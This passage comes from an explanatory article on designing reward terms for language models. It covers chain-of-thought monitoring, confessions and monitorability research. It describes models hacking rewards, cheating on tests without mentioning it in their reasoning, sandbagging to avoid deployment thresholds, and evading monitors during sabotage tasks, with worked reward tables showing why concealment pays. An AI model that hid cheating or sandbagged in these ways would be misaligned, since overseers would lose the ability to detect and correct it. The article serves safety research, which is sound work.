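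Giving honesty its own term does not prevent reward hacking, because an undetected lie scores as highly on that term as the truth. Changing the term's weight does not help either. A better measure might use the agent's internal processing as well as its behaviour, but developers would have to build it from data, and it could have errors of its own.

### Seeing one term rise while another falls

Separate terms are more useful for detecting hacking than for preventing it. In the hospital, as in the pandemic simulation, every rewarded term looks fine. If the managers also recorded staff rest, they would see it fall from the start. They would then know which trade-off to examine, which they could not learn from the total. The fall alone would not prove that the agent was hacking its reward, because staff also lose some rest in reaching the best row.

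The most informative measures may therefore be ones that training does not reward, for the same reason that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua test a system on requirements it has not seen. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a related method. It builds a reward from readable features, such as length, repetition and relevance to the question, and repeatedly checks during training whether this reward rises together with the score of a gold reward model. If the two scores diverge, developers can see which readable feature the model has over-optimized.

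Because their theorem implies that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using them only to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment. The validation has to include a measure other than the reward. If the hospital added rest to the agent's reward because its staff were tired, managers would need another measure, such as resignations or sick leave, to check whether the recorded rest was real.

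## Does it matter which output each term rewards?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a monitor, usually another language model, check this reasoning for signs of reward hacking or sabotage. They can also ask the model to report on its answer afterwards. Each text can have its own reward term, and developers can either add the terms together, as before, or let each one influence only the text it scores.

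### Adding terms and separating credit

Suppose a model responds to a prompt $x$ with a first text $u$ and then a second text $v$. One term, $R_1$, scores the first text. Another, $R_2$, scores the second, perhaps in light of the first. If developers add the terms, a basic reinforcement-learning update moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R_1 + R_2)\left(\nabla \log \pi(u \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(v \mid x, u)\right)\right]$$

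where each gradient ∇ points towards parameters that make the text in question more likely. If developers credit each term only to its own text, the direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 \nabla \log \pi(u \mid x) + R_2 \nabla \log \pi(v \mid x, u)\right]$$

The second expression lacks two products that appear in the first. The product of $R_1$ and the gradient for $v$ averages to zero, because $R_1$ is already fixed when the model writes $v$. The product of $R_2$ and the gradient for $u$ does not average to zero, so it gives the model an incentive to write a first text that will earn the second a high score. Separate credit removes that incentive.

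If $u$ is the reasoning and $v$ the answer, separate credit would stop the model from learning to reason in ways that lead to good answers. Separate credit is more attractive if $u$ is an answer and $v$ a report on it, because the model then has no incentive to change its answer for the sake of the report, for instance by making mistakes that are easy to describe.

### Rewards for the reasoning and the answer

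Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, 2026) studied rewards that add a term for the final output to a term for the written reasoning. In their account, the reasoning term shapes only the words of the reasoning, while the output term shapes the computation behind it, since the model has to do whatever work a good output requires.

Their running example is a model that writes code. The output term pays for passing a set of tests, and the reasoning term imposes a penalty if a monitor reads about a plan to cheat. Suppose the task is too hard to do honestly, passing is worth 10 and the penalty is $p$:

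| What the model does | Output term | Reasoning term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | −p | 10 − p |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If $p$ is above 10, an honest failure scores higher than open cheating. But hidden cheating scores highest whatever the penalty, so changing the weight on the reasoning term can't solve the problem. The only obstacle to hidden cheating is that the model may be unable to cheat without writing out the steps.

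Kaufmann and colleagues predict from the relation between two terms whether training will make the reasoning less informative. They distinguish three relations:

- In conflict: reasoning that scores well cannot describe the computation needed for a good output. The penalty for mentioning cheating is an example.
- Orthogonal: some reasoning both scores well and accurately describes the computation needed. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce in capitals that it is about to cheat.
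- Aligned: reasoning that scores well requires computation that also improves the output. A reward for logically sound steps is an example.

"Aligned" here describes two reward terms, and does not imply that the resulting agent does what people want.

The researchers tested the framework on two tasks, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version where the model learns from rewards shown in its prompt. In one task, the model inserted a backdoor, or hidden weakness, into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked coin flips to work out the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about coins. Monitoring became much less effective under in-conflict rewards but stayed effective under orthogonal and aligned ones.

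One of the in-conflict rewards was a penalty for long reasoning in the coin task. It pushed the model into abbreviations so terse that a reader could not tell what they referred to, even though the penalty did not mention coins or monitors. Developers commonly reward brevity to save computation, as in the GDPO experiments described earlier, so they could lose readable reasoning without anyone trying to hide anything.

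The in-conflict rewards were also much harder for the models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency to reason openly, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though it would have earned more reward. Longer training could still overcome that tendency.

The researchers acknowledge that it may be unclear in advance whether two terms are aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. A length limit, for example, might be orthogonal on easy problems, where a clear explanation fits, and in conflict on hard ones. They also could not test their prediction that aligned terms make reasoning easier to monitor, so the evidence shows only that aligned terms did no harm. The framework also assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent, and it mainly concerns tasks that the model cannot do without written reasoning.

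### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for text written after the answer. The company trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, whenever a system message asked for one. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.

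The answer earns its usual reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it. Scoring a confession does not require knowing in advance whether the model broke a rule, so developers can use confessions in ordinary training tasks as well as in special tests of honesty.

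OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%. It counts a case as a false negative when the model failed to follow its instructions and did not confess. The rate therefore appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If so, the model hid or missed 22% of its failures if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%.

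The model had also confessed fairly well before this training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a later, improved version of the training. After the training, the model was more likely to say it had broken a particular instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure, when it had misbehaved. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the errors they analysed, even in the model without confession training. The improvement may therefore come as much from more thorough reporting as from greater honesty.

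Results got worse on one test, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Some models deliberately underperform under such conditions, which is known as sandbagging. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. An overseer would miss this motive, which is more worrying than the wrong answers themselves. In a discussion of the post, one of its authors agreed that confessions were better at revealing what a model did than why.

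### When is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

A model that can deceive the judge of its answers could presumably also deceive the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie, but they don't claim that the judge of confessions is harder to fool.

In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model with a fake solution, so it earns more by cheating. It must then choose whether to admit that it cheated. A denial might also fool the judge half the time, but if the model admits it, it can point to the exact line of code where it cheated, and the judge can easily check that line. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, the model earns more by admitting it than by denying it.

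OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak judge grading both texts. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different number of words. Over training, the judge caught fewer of these failures, but the model admitted to a larger share of them, eventually close to 100%.

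The experiment suits confessions well, because anyone who is told that a sentence has the wrong length can count the words. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues described a harder case, in which a model has tampered with a measurement in a subtle way. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the judge will notice the tampering by itself, but a 5% chance that it will misunderstand an honest explanation and mark it as inaccurate. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected rewards are:

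| Confession | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Admits a few minor faults and omits the tampering | 0.999 |
| Explains the tampering | 0.95 |

The model earns more reward by not mentioning the tampering. One author replied that the team was exploring ways to strengthen the judge, such as giving it more computing time than the model, and was adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering. In this example, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the normal reward, because the judge would so rarely have reason to apply it. Improving the judge is more promising, since honesty earns more reward as soon as the judge is more likely to notice the tampering than to misunderstand an explanation of it.

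The commenter suggested a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault the model accurately admits. Separate credit makes this safer, because the bonus would not reward the model for committing the fault. It could still encourage the model to invent or exaggerate faults if the judge could not detect this.

A more capable model might also learn to predict what a judge would believe and write that instead of the truth. This earns the same reward as honesty when the judge is right, and more when the judge is wrong. The author accepted that a model that could predict its judge perfectly might well learn to do this, but argued that a model with imperfect predictions would be safer admitting the fault and giving the evidence. Another commenter proposed training on tasks where developers already know how the model can cheat, so that they can recognise an honest report even of a subtle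 trick. This works only if honesty in those tasks carries over to others, and a model that recognised the planted opportunities to cheat might be honest only about them.

A model can also fail to confess because it does not know it did anything wrong. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as over an ambiguous instruction or an unnoticed mistake. The fixed format also limits confessions, because a model may be honest about every instruction on its list and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

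Reasoning can reveal such problems, so the two methods complement each other. Barak and colleagues gave monitors the confession, the reasoning or both. In many tests, monitors with confessions did worse than monitors with reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. They note that many of these tests looked for hidden influences on an answer, such as a hint, so they were not a good match for reports of wrongdoing.

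### One set of weights

Separate credit controls which text a reward term acts on directly. But the same network writes all the texts, so an update that changes one can also change the others, for example by spreading a habit. Sharing a network has an advantage for confessions, because the model can draw on the internal state it had when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never wrote out.

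*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) reports that this happens to reasoning. OpenAI had proposed keeping reasoning informative by penalising only misbehaviour visible in the output, using a monitor that never saw the reasoning. The paper identifies two ways this training can still teach a model to hide things in its reasoning. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning.

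The second route is the product of $R_2$ and the gradient for $u$ in the formula above. Developers could close it by crediting the safety term only to the output, and task success to both the reasoning and the output. The first route would remain, because it runs through the shared weights. The paper introduces one mitigation for each problem and reports that they improved both monitoring and task performance compared with ordinary training.

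Researchers at Anthropic found a similar difficulty with honest reports. They trained models to be honest inside a specially marked block of text, hoping the models would treat it differently from their normal answers. When they had trained or prompted a model to lie about something in its answers, it told the same lies in the marked block. None of their attempts to set the block apart worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. This spread can also be useful, since training on honest reports about unrelated matters raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five other settings, including some where the researchers had trained the models to lie.

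In OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, by contrast, cheating in the answers did not spread to the confessions. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much the cheating would otherwise have spread. The lie was also a narrow one about word counts, whereas Anthropic's models had learned to conceal particular facts.

Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a team that reads its models' reasoning to find and repair faulty training tasks. The team removes the opportunities to cheat that models mention, so over many training runs this process may favour models that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

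### Reasoning in recent models

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly, but it has broken it by accident. Its disclosure, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, lists several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose graders saw the reasoning in some training runs. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (a monitor's ability to predict features of a model's behaviour), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

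Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with this analysis. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. The reviewer supposed that the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of these, and that the grader marked it down each time. About 15 episodes in a million would then have discouraged the model from mentioning such a desire. OpenAI's tests would probably miss such a small effect on the grader, but training runs are so large that it might still change what the model writes. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the model had learned to suppress concerning statements.

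Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of three of its models to graders in 8% of training episodes. The Redwood review nevertheless warned against focusing on such accidents. The effect that rewarding outputs has on reasoning might matter more, as might training new models on text from older models whose reasoning was already less informative.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for the evidence developers should have before they continue training a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. However, a grader that sees only the output will reward some cheating that the reasoning would have exposed. Monitors whose results don't feed into the reward can still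 look for this cheating, but developers then have to decide what to do with what they find, because repairing the training tasks creates the indirect pressure just described.

Earlier the same month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitors, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that Astra may be able to hide mainly tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the coding example, where a model can hide its cheating only if it can cheat without writing out the steps.

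The overview also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the system that raised those flags relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be due to poorer monitoring.

Astra's decline should not be blamed on reward terms alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* earlier found that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. By November 2026, the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control its content. Better pre-training and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement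 learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published eight days later, says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

A further reward term might reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor. The result is some evidence for the gain that Kaufmann and colleagues predicted but could not test. However, their definition of aligned terms requires the reasoning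 to improve the output, which informative reasoning does not necessarily do.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives the mathematics behind this kind of reward. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ some property of the output that a monitor wants to detect, such as whether it cheats. The mutual information $I(O;Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output, beyond what the prompt does. It has two parts:

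$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$$

The monitor needs the first part, but the reward depends on the total. A model could raise the total by writing more about harmless details of its output and no more about its cheating. The paper argues that monitoring cannot get worse if training only adds relevant information to the reasoning. Even then, a model could in principle get the full reward by copying its answer into its reasoning, which would give a monitor no information beyond the answer itself.
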